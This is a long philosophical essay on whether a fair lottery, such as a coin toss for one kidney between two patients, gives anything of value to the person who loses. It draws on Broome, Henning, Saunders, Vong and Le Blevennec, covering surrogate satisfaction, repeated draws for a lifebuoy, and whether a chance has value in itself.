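# Whether a fair chance is worth anything to someone who ends up harmed

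## What it means to have had a fair chance

People often draw lots for things they cannot share. Schools with more applicants than places have used lotteries, armies have used them to pick conscripts, and many philosophers recommend them for allocating scarce organs. The losers get nothing, but they had the same chance as the winners, and most people think this counts for something. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether it does, and those who think it does disagree about what the chance was worth. A similar dispute arises over policies that expose many people to a danger and end up harming a few.

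A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who will each die without it. They are equally ill and equally likely to recover, and nobody has promised the kidney to either. The doctor tosses a coin, heads for Ann and tails for Bob. It lands heads, so Ann lives and Bob dies. What, if anything, did Bob gain from the toss?

Most writers on the subject think the doctor was at least right to toss the coin. But Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, grants only that a lottery can be a handy way to reach a hard decision, and sees no convincing reason to think that morality requires one when the doctor could simply pick a patient. The toss therefore needs a defence, and most defences rely heavily on what it did for the loser.

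### Claims and lotteries

Ann and Bob have equal claims to the kidney. A claim to a good is a reason to give it to a particular person because it is owed to them. The idea comes from the philosopher John Broome, whose account of fairness later writers keep returning to. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the examples of children, who have a claim to their parents' attention, and students, who have a claim to proper teaching. Needing a good, or standing to gain from it, is not enough to give someone a claim. Somebody who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour they once helped, but hardly on the rest of the street. Some good reasons for giving a person something are not claims either. If Ann were a surgeon who would go on to save other people, the doctor would have an extra reason to operate on her, but would not owe that to Ann.

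A fair lottery is a procedure for giving each claimant the same probability of getting a good or escaping a harm. "Fair" here describes the device, as in "a fair coin", and doesn't imply that anyone ought to use it. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, calls a lottery "just" only when it is an appropriate way to resolve the conflict, so a fair lottery between very unequal claimants need not be just. Vong (2015), in *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, gives the example of a single dose of medicine that can either save one patient's life or relieve another's mild headache. Tossing a fair coin to decide who gets it would be absurd, even though it would give both patients equal chances.

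### Before and after the toss

Ann and Bob are equal ex ante, meaning judged by the prospects they face before the outcome, because each has a probability of one half. But they are very unequal ex post, when judged by how they actually fare.

The doctor could make the patients equal ex post only by throwing the kidney away. Saunders thinks this would be a gratuitous waste. On Piller's reading, Broome accepts that it would be perfectly fair, because he thinks fairness requires only that equal claims be treated equally. But Broome thinks the doctor should still save somebody, since the good of saving a life outweighs the loss in fairness. On this view, a coin toss is fairer than simply giving Ann the kidney, but less fair than giving it to no one. Vong assumes instead that fairness has an absolute component as well as a comparative one, so a zero chance for everybody is less fair than a certainty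 for everybody.

The ex ante equality looks worthless under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In that theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If saving Ann and saving Bob are equally good, each with value *v*, the toss is worth ½*v* + ½*v* = *v*, exactly what the doctor would achieve by giving Ann the kidney without a toss. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967, in an argument that Piller recounts, that this conflicts with what people feel about fairness, since the toss is fair and the outright gift is not. If Diamond was right, the sum leaves something out, and much of the argument about losers is over what that something is and whether Bob had any of it.

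"Chance" can mean either epistemic probability or objective chance. Epistemic probability is how likely something is given the evidence a person has, even if the facts already decide the matter. Objective chance is how likely it is given all the evidence anyone could have. Suppose the doctor tosses the coin and covers it before anyone looks, and it has landed heads, so Bob will not get the kidney. For everybody in the room, the epistemic probability that he will get it is still one half, but his objective chance is already zero, because somebody could find out by looking. While the coin was still spinning, his objective chance was about one half, if no measurement people could make would have told them how it would land.

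Saunders thinks a lottery needs only equal epistemic probabilities to be fair. On this view, the covered coin is acceptable, and so is a biased coin if nobody knows which way it is biased. Henning describes a case that suggests otherwise. Everyone reasonably believes that a coin is fair, but after the toss scientists discover that it was heavily biased against the loser. Many people who favour lotteries will feel that the loser now has a complaint, although nobody cheated.

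Critics challenged the American draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970 because the organisers seemed not to have mixed the lots properly. Birth dates came out in clusters that thorough mixing would have made extremely unlikely. Apparently no one suspected the organisers of knowingly favouring any group. *Let them Eat Chances* (Wasserman 1996) opens with the social theorist Jon Elster's question of whether draws that were non-random in this way were also unfair. Philosophers still dispute which kind of probability fairness requires.

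### What a chance is good for

Some things, such as happiness, are good in themselves, meaning that they make a life or a situation better apart from what they lead to. Other things are instruments, good only for what they lead to, as a key is good for opening a door. Common sense treats chances as instruments. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* describes the ordinary view that people care about their chances of getting cancer because they want to avoid cancer, and about the chance of rain because they prefer sunshine. If chances are good only as instruments, Bob's chance was worth having while it could still lead to a kidney and was worth nothing once the coin had landed.

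Even the comparison with a key may overstate what a chance is worth, because a key helps open the door, whereas a probability may be only a weight that people use to work out what to expect. If the kidney would give either patient twenty more years, a half chance of it has an expected value of ten years. That figure is useful to a patient choosing between this lottery and another treatment, but neither patient gets ten years, since Ann gets twenty and Bob gets none.

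One way to test for a value beyond this is to hold the outcome fixed and vary the chance. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How valuable are chances?*, imagine a person who wins a lottery and then learns that the odds were one in ten billion. Under a thesis they call Chance Neutrality, the long odds should make no difference to the winner, because once it is given that something is true or false, its earlier chance of being true should be a matter of practical indifference. Applied to Bob, the thesis implies that, given that he dies without the kidney, it should not matter whether he had a half chance of getting it or none. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that rationality does not require anyone to accept Chance Neutrality. If they are right, Bob can care about having had the chance without being irrational, but it does not yet follow that the chance made him better off.

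### Three questions about Bob

People who say that Bob "at least had a fair chance" may mean that the chance made his life better, that it made his treatment fair, or that it removes his complaint. These claims are easy to confuse, but the truth of one does not guarantee the truth of the others. A complaint here is an objection that a person can justifiably make on their own behalf to how others treated them. Grief and bad luck are not enough to give someone a complaint, and if Bob has one, he still has it even though he is no longer there to voice it.

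A person's life can go better even if they aren't treated fairly. Hope is probably the most obvious good a lottery could do a loser. *Strictly Eating Chances* (2017), a lottery advocate's post on Equality by Lot, even proposes drawing school places in four weekly rounds so that more applicants can keep hoping for longer. But people can have that hope without a fair draw. Suppose the doctor chooses Ann on Monday and tells Bob that there will be a toss on Friday. Bob has a better week than he would have had otherwise, but the toss is a sham. He has been treated unfairly and has about as strong a complaint as anyone could have.

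A fair toss does not always answer the loser's complaint either. Suppose the hospital had two kidneys, carelessly let one spoil, and then tossed a fair coin to decide whether Ann or Bob got the other. If Bob lost, the toss was still fair to both of them, but that does not answer his objection that the hospital wasted the kidney that would have saved him.

A person who had no chance can also have no complaint. Suppose Bob hears that Ann has small children and, freely and with a clear head, asks the doctor to give her the kidney. The doctor does so without tossing a coin. Bob had no chance of getting the kidney and his life was shorter as a result, but he has no complaint.

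Defenders of lotteries have proposed at least four things that the loser receives, and these do not all bear on the same question. One is a share of the good. The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, whom Henning quotes, hold that an equal lottery can divide an indivisible good "probabilistically", giving half a chance to each claimant. Broome uses the term surrogate satisfaction for what a claimant is said to get from a chance at such a good. The idea that the loser receives a share is mainly a view about fairness. Another proposal is that the loser receives a benefit, so that Bob is better off than he would have been with no chance. Saunders believes that "the chance of a benefit is itself a benefit", because almost everyone would rather have a chance than none.

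The phrase "let them eat chances" comes from the title of Wasserman's 1996 article and plays on "let them eat cake". It mocks the idea that people who don't get the good have still received something because they had a chance at it.

The other two candidates do not require Bob to have received a share of some good. The toss may have shown both patients that the doctor was treating them equally and did not rank one life above the other. Or Bob's fair chance may have been a fact about his own case, that he could have won. Henning, though sceptical, concedes that there is some comfort here, since it is better to be able to tell a loser that he had the same chance as the winner than that the doctor chose the other patient for no particular reason. It is harder to say whether this kind of comfort answers a complaint or only makes it easier to bear.

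### Lotteries and risky policies

Most people harmed by chance never took part in a lottery. Suppose a health authority vaccinates all 50,000 people in a town threatened by a deadly disease. The vaccine saves many lives, but it also kills about one person in every thousand, and nobody can tell beforehand who will die. As in the kidney case, everyone has equal prospects ex ante, at least as far as anyone knows. Ex post, about fifty people are dead, while many of their neighbours are alive because of the vaccine. The authority can tell the bereaved what the doctor can tell Bob's family, that everyone had the same chance.

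But the doctor used the coin to be fair, while the authority never wanted any randomness. The randomness is a side effect of pursuing the benefit, and if a blood test could pick out the people whom the vaccine would kill, the authority would gladly use it. So nobody has arranged for the odds to be equal, and they may well not be, since an undetected condition might make the vaccine ten times more dangerous for some people than for others. Also, either Ann or Bob had to die whatever the doctor did, whereas the authority might have been able to save some of the fifty by choosing a safer vaccine or a slower programme.

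If the townspeople did not agree to the vaccine programme, it exposes them to an imposed risk, which is a risk that one party's choice creates for others without their agreement. The vaccine's risks are also separate, meaning that they fall on each person independently. In a large group, some people will therefore almost certainly be harmed, though most will not. The probability that all 50,000 escape harm is 0.999^50,000, which is effectively zero.

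Suppose the same town instead lies below a dam that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting and drowning everybody. Each resident again faces a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and the expected number of deaths is again fifty. But this is a common risk, meaning that a single event decides whether all of them are harmed or none are. The odds are 999 to 1 that nobody dies. If the dam does burst, all 50,000 die, and no neighbour in the town has run the same risk and survived.

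## A chance as a share of the good

If the doctor had a pie to share between Ann and Bob, she could cut it in half and wouldn't need to flip a coin. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin counts a good as divisible when its parts are still goods, as with a pie or $1,000. A kidney isn't divisible in this sense, because half a kidney would save neither patient. But perhaps the doctor can divide the chance of getting the kidney. If that chance is a kind of share, the coin flip gave Bob as large a share as Ann.

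### Dividing a kidney by odds

Kornhauser and Sager, quoted by Piller, state this view in a general form. If there are *G* units of a good and *P* people with equal claims to it, a lottery gives each person a *G/P* chance of one unit. Ann and Bob each get a chance of one half, but the chance is much smaller in larger draws. Hersch and Rowe, in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, cite private rafting trips through the Grand Canyon. The National Park Service allows 503 of them a year and received more than 20,000 applications in 2015, so an equal draw would have given each applicant a chance of about one in forty. Kornhauser and Sager regard such a draw as just, since people with equal entitlements receive equal allocations.

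Hersch and Rowe call chances a "secondary good", which is worth sharing out when there is not enough of the thing people really want. They argue that a chance is not an arbitrary consolation prize, because it is a chance of that very thing. A patient whose pharmacy has run out of a medicine would sensibly pay something for a ticket with a 90 per cent chance of getting it later that day. This is a reason to value a ticket before the draw, but it does not show that the ticket is still worth anything to someone who has lost.

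Piller objects that a lottery divides the good "in name only". When two people split $1,000, each has $500 and nothing is left over. When the doctor tosses a coin for the kidney, each patient gets a half chance, but the whole kidney still goes to one of them. In the rafting draw, every applicant gets a one-in-forty chance, and 503 of them also go rafting. If these chances were shares of the good, everyone would have had their share before the draw, and nearly everyone would have lost it in the draw.

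A case that Henning uses for another purpose shows what a real division would look like. Two patients have the same disease, and a doctor has 100 units of a drug, each of which adds one percentage point to a patient's probability of recovering. If each patient takes 50 units, each has a half chance, as Ann and Bob did. But here the chances are independent, so there is a 25 per cent chance that both recover and a 25 per cent chance that neither does. A patient who dies after taking 50 units still got half of the drug. Bob got no part of the kidney, and he could have lived only if Ann had died.

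Henning also argues that survival does not come in halves, and that better surgery or a bigger lifeboat would not change this. A defender of the share view could accept this and reply that Bob's chance was still worth half as much as surviving. Expected utility theory supplies that figure, because if Bob's preferences are consistent, economists can represent them with numbers that place a half chance of living halfway between death and life. Henning thinks this reply mistakes a way of representing preferences for a real quantity. The numbers describe which gambles Bob would accept, and it doesn't follow that he had half of anything.

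This objection is strongest when lives are at stake. When less is at stake, it makes some sense to say that a half chance of a good is half as good as the good itself, since a rafter might trade a 50% chance of a long trip for a certain weekend on the river. But a rafter who turns down the weekend and then loses the draw gets neither the weekend nor the trip.

*Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* proposes that chances may have diminishing marginal value, as money does, so that going from no chance to a half chance is worth more than going from a half chance to certainty. The shares would then add up to more than the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that a chance *p* of the kidney is worth √*p*. Giving the kidney straight to Ann is then worth 1 to her and 0 to Bob, while a fair toss is worth about 0.71 to each of them, or 1.41 in total. That would explain why Diamond and many others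 think the toss is better than the gift. But this explanation doesn't rely on claims, so it seems to favour drawing lots even for presents that nobody is owed. The total of 1.41 also applies only before the coin lands. If Ann wins, she then has 1 and Bob has 0, as they would have without the toss.

Henning objects to the view that Bob had a claim only to an equal chance of the kidney, and so received everything he was owed. He argues that this is circular, because the question was why the doctor owes the patients an equal chance at all. He also finds it more natural to think that the chance matters to them because the kidney does. If the hospital had published a rule that it settles ties by tossing a coin, one could say without circularity that Bob had a claim to a toss. But his claim would come from the rule, and most defenders of lotteries think the doctor should toss a coin whether or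 not there is such a rule.

Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, describes Wasserman as holding that lotteries can express people's equal status but add nothing to fairness. Wasserman denies that losers have received a share of anything merely because they had a chance. We can see the appeal of this view by imagining a second hospital, where the doctor gives Ann the only kidney without a toss. Bob dies in both hospitals, and he has received the same things in each unless we count the chance itself.

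### What Broome means by surrogate satisfaction

Broome's claim is more guarded than Kornhauser and Sager's, since he thinks that even a fair toss leaves some unfairness. He writes that a lottery can achieve "a sort of partial equality in satisfaction", because everyone gets a chance, and a chance is a surrogate satisfaction. He adds that this works only if a chance of the good does count as a surrogate satisfaction of a claim to it. Henning and the political theorist Peter Stone take him to mean that the doctor, who doesn't have enough kidneys, hands out chances as substitutes for them. If they are right, Broome holds a cautious version of the share view and has to answer the same objections.

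Piller thinks that Henning and Stone have misread Broome. On Piller's reading, Broome cares about equal treatment. The doctor treats Ann and Bob equally by including both in the toss, but unequally by giving only one of them a kidney. The toss is therefore partly fair, whether or not a chance is a good. Broome wrote in 1984 that a lottery is imperfectly fair because it doesn't treat people perfectly equally, not because some people go without. For Piller, this means that the toss partly satisfies the demands of fairness without satisfying any part of Bob's claim to the kidney.

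Piller's reading may well rescue Broome from the objections, but only by giving up the thought that Bob got a share. It also leaves unexplained why equal chances matter more than other kinds of equal treatment. The doctor could wear the same coat when she visits each patient, and nobody thinks that would make it any fairer to give Ann the kidney. Equal chances presumably matter more because they are chances of the thing that both patients have a claim to. So even on Piller's reading, having a chance must be connected in some way to having one's claim met, and Broome's proviso suggests he knew he was relying on such a connection.

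### One lifebuoy and several draws

One way to test that connection is to hold a second draw. If losing a fair draw satisfies all or part of a person's claim, the loser should enter the next draw with no claim or a weaker one.

Suppose a storm throws two sailors, Amir and Beth, into the sea, and their ship has only one lifebuoy. The captain draws lots and Beth wins. Before the captain can throw her the buoy, Carl and Dina fall in too. Vong devised this case as an objection to Broome, and Le Blevennec (2023) sets out the odds in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*. If Amir's claim is gone because he had his chance, the captain should hold a new draw among Beth, Carl and Dina, each with a one-in-three chance. Beth then has to win twice, so her overall chance, judged before the first draw, is ½ × ⅓, or one in six. Amir's overall chance is the same, because he would have been in Beth's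 position if he had won. But Carl and Dina each have a one-in-three chance, so they are twice as likely to survive as Amir and Beth just because they fell in later.

Treating a half chance as halving a claim doesn't help, because Beth had the same half chance as Amir in the first draw, so her claim should be halved too. If the captain then sets the odds in proportion to the claims, Amir and Beth each get a one in six chance, while Carl and Dina each get one in three. The overall odds are as unequal as before, and Beth has lost the benefit of winning.

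Suppose instead that nobody else falls in, but after the draw the captain finds a second lifebuoy in a locker. She obviously owes it to Amir to throw it to him. If losing the draw had used up his claim to a rescue, she could leave the buoy in the locker without wronging him. So his chance in the draw satisfied at most a claim to the first buoy, not his claim to be saved.

Vong concludes that each sailor has a claim to the benefit and a claim to a fair procedure. Only an actual rescue satisfies the claim to the benefit, and a sailor who loses a fair draw still has that claim. The captain satisfies the claim to a fair procedure by giving each sailor an appropriate chance. When Carl and Dina fall in, the first draw is no longer fair to everybody who needs the buoy, so the captain should ignore its result and hold a new one that gives all four a one-in-four chance. Vong also applies his theory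 to the distribution of corneas, where patients join the pool and new tissue arrives over time.

This gives a fairly clear account of what a loser like Bob received. The doctor fully satisfied his claim to a fair procedure and did nothing to satisfy his claim to the kidney, so the account doesn't need a surrogate halfway between the two. But Henning thought nobody was entitled to assume a claim to a chance, and a claim to a procedure looks very similar. The lifebuoy case gives the distinction some support, because the distinction helps explain what the captain should do, but it doesn't explain why she owes the sailors a draw in the first place.

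Le Blevennec reports that Broome was not persuaded, because Beth's win counts for nothing under Vong's procedure. New sailors could keep falling in, and Beth could win every draw except the last and still drown. She might even lose the second draw to Amir, whom she has already beaten. Broome suggested to Vong that the captain should instead hold later draws between the previous winner and the newcomers, and adjust the odds to make everyone's overall chance appropriate. In this case, Beth would have a half chance in the second draw, and Carl and Dina would have a quarter each. Before the first draw, Beth's overall chance would then be ½ × ½, or one in four, the same as everyone else's.

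| Sailor | Amir excluded, equal odds for the rest | Vong: all four re-enter | Broome's suggestion, as Le Blevennec develops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir, who lost the first draw | 0 (1/6 overall) | 1/4 (1/4 overall) | 0 (1/4 overall) |
| Beth, who won it | 1/3 (1/6 overall) | 1/4 (1/4 overall) | 1/2 (1/4 overall) |
| Carl and Dina, each | 1/3 (1/3 overall) | 1/4 (1/4 overall) | 1/4 (1/4 overall) |

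*Chances in the second draw, with overall chances in brackets.*

Vong answers with a case about a defective buoy. It will save whoever gets it, but with a lot more stress than a normal one. Beth wins it in a draw against Amir. The captain then finds a normal buoy and throws it to Beth, leaving the defective one for Amir. It would be absurd for Beth to complain that she didn't get the buoy she won. Vong takes this to show that winning never gave her a claim to a particular buoy. Her claim is to survival, and all the sailors have that claim.

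Le Blevennec replies that Beth may have grounds for a complaint without having any reason to make it, because the captain's mistake left her better off. Le Blevennec then reverses the case, so that Beth wins the normal buoy but the captain throws it to Amir and gives Beth a defective one that turns up later. Both survive, but Beth comes out of the water gasping while Amir is calm. It wouldn't be absurd for her to ask why Amir got the buoy she had won. Vong can't easily explain this if Beth's only claim was to survive, since she did survive.

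In correspondence, Vong asked Le Blevennec to consider two equally good buoys instead, to remove self-interest from the case. If Beth wins a red buoy and the captain throws her an identical blue one, Vong suggested, surely she has no complaint. Le Blevennec accepts that Beth does, strictly speaking, have a complaint, but a trivial one that calls for no apology or compensation. She would rather accept some trivial complaints than leave a serious one unexplained.

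Her reversed case is suggestive, but it gives Beth two possible grounds for complaint. The captain ignores Beth's win, and she also gives Amir the better buoy without holding a draw for it, which is objectionable anyway. A better test would have the captain toss a coin for the normal buoy after finding the second one, with Beth losing the toss. If Beth could still complain, her complaint would have to rest on the earlier win. Her complaint would probably survive, but the intuition is weaker than in the original.

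Le Blevennec turns Broome's suggestion into a general rule that the winner of each draw takes over the odds the losers would have had in the next one. If Beth wins again and a fifth sailor falls in, she goes into the third draw with a four-fifths chance and the newcomer with one fifth. Both then have an overall chance of one in five, since Beth's is ½ × ½ × ⅘ = ⅕. A draw with only one sailor in the water doesn't count, because there is nothing to settle.

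The rule is hard on Amir, who is still in the water with no chance of getting the buoy, while Carl, who fell in a minute ago, has a one-in-four chance. Le Blevennec thinks that Amir has no legitimate complaint, because he took part in a fair process and his overall chance was the same as everyone else's. This can sound as if having had that chance already satisfied his claim. But leaving him out can also be justified on the ground that the first draw settled whether he or Beth had priority, and the arrival of other sailors doesn't justify reopening that question. Similarly, someone who loses a lawsuit usually can't bring it again, but nobody thinks that the hearing gave them part of the damages. So a captain could follow Le Blevennec's rule even if losing chances satisfy no claims.

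### How much unfairness a fair draw removes

The two hospitals in which Bob dies, one with a toss and one without, have the same distribution of kidneys. If the hospital with the toss was fairer, it must be because of how that distribution came about. *On the contribution of ex ante equality to ex post fairness* (2017), by the political theorist Keith Hyams, examines how equal prospects affect the fairness of the outcome. A fair draw might make the unequal result fair, as people often say about a game of cards. But card players choose to put up a stake, whereas Bob would have died without the kidney whether or not he agreed to a draw. Broome thinks the draw removes only some of the unfairness.

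How much unfairness the toss leaves depends partly on what counts as unfair. Broome counts only the inequality between Ann and Bob. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises him for treating fairness as purely relative, so that it never requires anybody to satisfy a claim. Piller, defending Broome, imagines a lecturer who marks every student's essay by throwing dice. The students have plenty to object to, but on Broome's account the lecturer has not been unfair, because they all got the same treatment. Piller suggests calling it unjust instead. If Saunders is right, however, it is unfair in itself that Bob goes without the kidney, as well as unfair by comparison with Ann. Equal odds don't reduce the first unfairness, so the toss leaves more unfairness than Broome thinks.

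Broome doesn't have a formula for how much a draw is worth. Suppose a rescuer can save either five people or one, and all six have equal claims. According to Lazenby, Broome thinks that tossing a coin is the fairest way to choose, because it gives each person a 50% chance. On average, three people would survive, two fewer than if the rescuer went to the larger group. Broome allows other moral considerations to outweigh fairness, so he can still say that the rescuer should save the five, but someone has to judge whether equal chances are worth an average of two lives.

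Unequal claims raise the same difficulty within fairness. Piller imagines two colleagues who finish a job early, so that one of them can go home. One has done slightly more of the work, and their claims stand at 51 to 49. Broome would probably favour a lottery with those odds. The weaker claim would have a 49 per cent chance of winning, but he thinks it would be more unfair to take that chance away. If the claims stood at 90 to 10, Piller would send the harder worker home without a draw, since the loss of a 10 per cent chance matters less than the risk of rewarding someone who did a ninth as much work. He thinks Broome's theory allows this, because it leaves us to judge which unfairness is greater.

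Lazenby thinks the comparison is a mistake. He accepts that entering a claim into a lottery gives it some surrogate satisfaction, but he thinks this matters only when the outcomes are equally fair. Ann and Bob have equal claims, so it is equally fair for either to get the kidney, and their chances can count. But if the strengths of their claims were 51 and 49, it would be fairer for the stronger claimant to win, and no amount of surrogate satisfaction could justify risking the other result. Piller says that Broome's theory, properly understood, already answers Lazenby's worries, though he doesn't discuss them in detail.

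One objection to Lazenby comes from Broome's early work. If two equally hungry people should each have a half chance of some food, it seems implausible that one of them should lose that whole chance if they become slightly less needy. Lazenby has to accept this sudden drop. He could reply that any tie-breaker stops mattering once there is no tie. But then the chance matters less to fairness than the smallest difference between two people's claims, so having had it gives the loser little.

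Lazenby thinks a chance that fails is still worth something, and argues against Wasserman that we need to count past chances to make sense of repeated draws. Suppose a hospital gets one ticket each week that gives its holder a one-in-ten chance of a cure. Ann had last week's ticket and it failed, while Bob has not had one. It seems clear that Bob should get this week's. If a failed chance is worth nothing, it is hard to see why last week's ticket should matter. Wasserman could reply that giving both tickets to Ann would express a lower regard for Bob. But presumably it would do so only because Ann has already had one, which suggests that the first ticket counts for something.

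The same reasoning is much harder to accept when the loser can take part in the next draw. In the kidney case, suppose that Bob is still alive a week after losing the toss to Ann, and that a second kidney arrives along with Carol, who is just as ill as he is. With two kidneys for three patients, Kornhauser and Sager's formula would give each patient a two-thirds chance overall. The doctor would then have to give Carol a two-thirds chance of the second kidney and Bob only one third, since ½ + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔. Lazenby's argument also seems to favour Carol. Vong would presumably give them equal odds, because losing the toss did not weaken Bob's claim to be saved, and Le Blevennec's rule wouldn't exclude Bob, because he lost a draw for a different kidney. It would be strange to tell Bob that his odds are worse than Carol's because he already had a 50% chance of getting the first kidney.

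## Whether the chance itself benefits the loser

Saunders thinks that having a chance at the kidney benefited Bob, even if losing the toss left his claim to it untouched. He argues from what people would agree to if they didn't know who they were going to be. The philosopher John Rawls held that people in that position would follow the maximin rule, which is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The political theorist Peter Stone objected that maximin gives them no reason to prefer a lottery to an arbitrary choice, because somebody goes without the good either way and the worst outcome is the same.

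Saunders replies that a person who loses a lottery has at least had a chance, and that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. Maximin then requires making the smallest chance as large as possible, which means giving everyone an equal chance. His evidence is that people commonly prefer to have a chance, though he admits in a footnote that others dispute the claim and that he can't defend it there.

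### What the preference proves

Henning accepts that people prefer having a chance, that they are rational to do so, and even that it is better for them to have one. But Bob wants a half chance of the kidney because it might get him the kidney, and, as with the ticket for scarce medicine, this is a reason to value the chance before the draw. Stone's objection was about how the loser ends up. To answer it, Saunders must show that Bob, if he loses, is better off than someone who dies having had no chance, and Bob's preference doesn't show that.

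In Henning's example, several people are hungry and there is one can of food. The organisers could give everybody a can opener and then decide who gets the can, or they could give one person both the can and an opener. If they hand out openers first, everyone should take one, because the can would be useless without it. So everyone prefers having an opener to having none. But nobody has a reason to hope that the organisers will hand out openers first, and Henning says it would be "a mean joke" to tell the hungry people that at least they each got their own can opener.

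Henning does not claim that chances are exactly like can openers, and one difference helps Saunders. Whoever gets the can also gets an opener, so nobody loses anything if the organisers skip the first step, whereas a patient with no chance of a kidney is certain to go without it. This shows only that a chance is worth having when the alternative is certain death. To find out whether the chance has any value of its own, we need to compare two procedures that leave Bob equally likely to live.

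### A coin or a name on a piece of paper

In a case Henning describes, the doctor will either toss a fair coin between Bob and Ann or save the one whose name somebody has already written on a piece of paper. Bob doesn't know whose name it is and thinks it equally likely to be his or Ann's. Henning thinks Bob has no reason to hope for the coin or pay anything to get it, since he is 50% likely to survive either way. If Bob would pay extra for the coin, he seems to be counting his 50% chance twice, once as a prospect of survival and again as a benefit in itself.

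Some people would still prefer the coin. In a problem from 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. One explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. Henning thinks this probably explains why people prefer the coin too. To remove this influence, he changes the case so that Bob is sure the name on the paper is more likely to be his than Ann's.

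Suppose that survival is worth 100 to Bob, death is worth 0, and having a chance is worth 2 in itself. The coin is then worth ½ × 100 + 2 = 52. If Bob is 51% confident that the name on the paper is his, the paper is worth only 51, because his uncertainty about what somebody has already written is just ignorance and doesn't add the bonus. So Bob should choose the coin, although it makes him less likely to live. If a thousand patients in his position did the same, about ten more would die. A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem. If it were 0.1, Bob should still prefer the coin to a 50.05% prospect of rescue.

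*Chance as a guide to life* (Bradley 2025) defends a principle that makes this look irrational. It argues that when two actions have the same two possible outcomes, we should choose the one that gives the preferred outcome the higher chance. The principle is about objective chances, and the name on the paper is already settled, so Bob can't apply it directly. But his evidence is the best guide he has, and it favours the paper.

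### Ways to keep the bonus

Saunders could avoid this result, because he thinks epistemic probabilities are enough for a fair lottery. If they are also enough for the bonus, the paper scores 51 + 2 = 53 and Bob should choose it. Henning objects that nobody could then mistakenly believe a lottery was fair. Saunders has a partial answer. He requires only that nobody have a warranted belief that one result is more likely, and people's beliefs can be unwarranted.

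But Henning also objects that a loser's benefit can't plausibly consist in "being left in the dark". This objection is harder to answer. Suppose the doctor has secretly written Ann's name on a piece of paper, and Bob knows only that it has a name on it. If ignorance is enough for the benefit, Bob gets the full benefit of a half chance even though the doctor has already decided against him, and a nurse who told him the truth would take that benefit away.

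A defender could instead use the bonus only to break ties. Bob would then choose the coin if his odds of survival were equal, but he would choose the paper if it gave him even slightly better odds. This stops him from accepting worse odds of survival to get the bonus, but it leaves the chance worth almost nothing. People accept tiny extra risks of death to save small amounts of money, such as by driving across town to a cheaper shop. If saving a dollar is worth some tiny risk of death and having a chance is not worth any, then having a chance is worth less than a dollar.

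*Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* proposes that chances have diminishing value. This looks more promising because it does not add a fixed bonus for the draw. Suppose again that a chance *p* of a good is worth √*p* times as much as the good itself. If survival is worth 100, a 50% chance of it is worth 70.7 and a 51% chance is worth 71.4, so Bob would never choose a coin with worse odds over one with better odds.

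The same curve fits the bets on Ellsberg's urn. In a simplified version, the 60 balls that aren't red are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability. A bet on red has a one-third chance of winning either way, while a bet on black has either a two-thirds chance or none. If the prize is worth 1, the bet on red is worth √⅓, or about 0.58, and the bet on black is worth the average of √⅔ and 0, or about 0.41.

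But the proposal makes the choice between the coin and the paper worse. If Bob's name is on the paper, his objective chance of rescue is already 1, and if it isn't, his chance is 0. The curve doesn't raise either value, so if he is 51% confident that his name is on the paper, the paper is still worth only 51. The fair coin is worth 70.7, so Bob should prefer it even if he is 70% confident. He should also prefer a draw with a 27% chance of survival to the paper at 51%. A gentler curve would give less extreme numbers, but any curve that makes a half chance worth more than half of survival implies that he should sometimes accept worse odds.

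The recommendation also depends on whether we treat the coin as offering life or threatening death. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* applies the same idea to losses and finds that diminishing value can then make people prefer unknown odds. If death counts as a loss of 100, a half chance of death is worth −70.7, while the paper at 50% is worth only −50, so Bob should choose the paper. Some of the experiments on losing money that the article cites found a preference for unknown odds, and others found little preference either way. A defender could say that Bob will die without the kidney, so the coin offers him a gain, but it would be strange for his reason to want a chance to depend on this.

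Stefánsson and Bradley would let Bob choose the coin if he cares about having a chance. They agree that someone who wants only the money would be irrational to choose a 0.2 chance of $100 over a 0.3 chance. But they describe a mountaineer who values climbs partly for their danger, and who prefers a climb that might fail to one that is bound to succeed. Because she values the risk itself, the two climbs have different outcomes for her. If Bob feels similarly about fair tosses, then dying after one is a different outcome for him from dying because of the paper. Stefánsson and Bradley claim only that chances can be good in themselves to people who value them that way, so a loser who doesn't gets no extra benefit from having had one.

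Stefánsson and Bradley have another example that is closer to Bob's case. A father decides to give a watch to one of his two sons. The other son doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged, and he is satisfied only when his father agrees to toss a coin for it. He can't want the chance as a means of getting the watch. Stefánsson and Bradley say that having a chance is part of being treated equally by his father. This seems right, but it suggests that the son cares about how his father treats him, and a patient who cares only about surviving has no such reason to want a coin toss.

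Henning sets aside "heroic preferences" for a fair procedure over a better prospect of survival. He thinks they are probably rare, and that a defender of lotteries must first show a moral reason to have them. The share view also holds that a chance answers Bob's claim to be saved, so we should ask what Bob would choose if he cared only about survival. He would choose whatever made him most likely to live.

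### After the coin has landed

Henning then supposes that Bob has lost the toss, and the authorities tell him they may declare it invalid and hold a new one with worse odds for him. If they do, Bob will never have had a 50% chance of the kidney, because a toss gives a patient that chance only if people act on the result. So if the chance was a benefit in itself, a new toss would take that benefit away.

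If the benefit is proportional to the odds, so that a 50% chance is worth 2 in itself and a 1% chance is worth 0.04, then a new draw with a 1% chance of survival would be worth only 1.04 to Bob, so he should ask the authorities to let his defeat stand. This is absurd, and Henning thinks Bob should welcome a new chance, however small.

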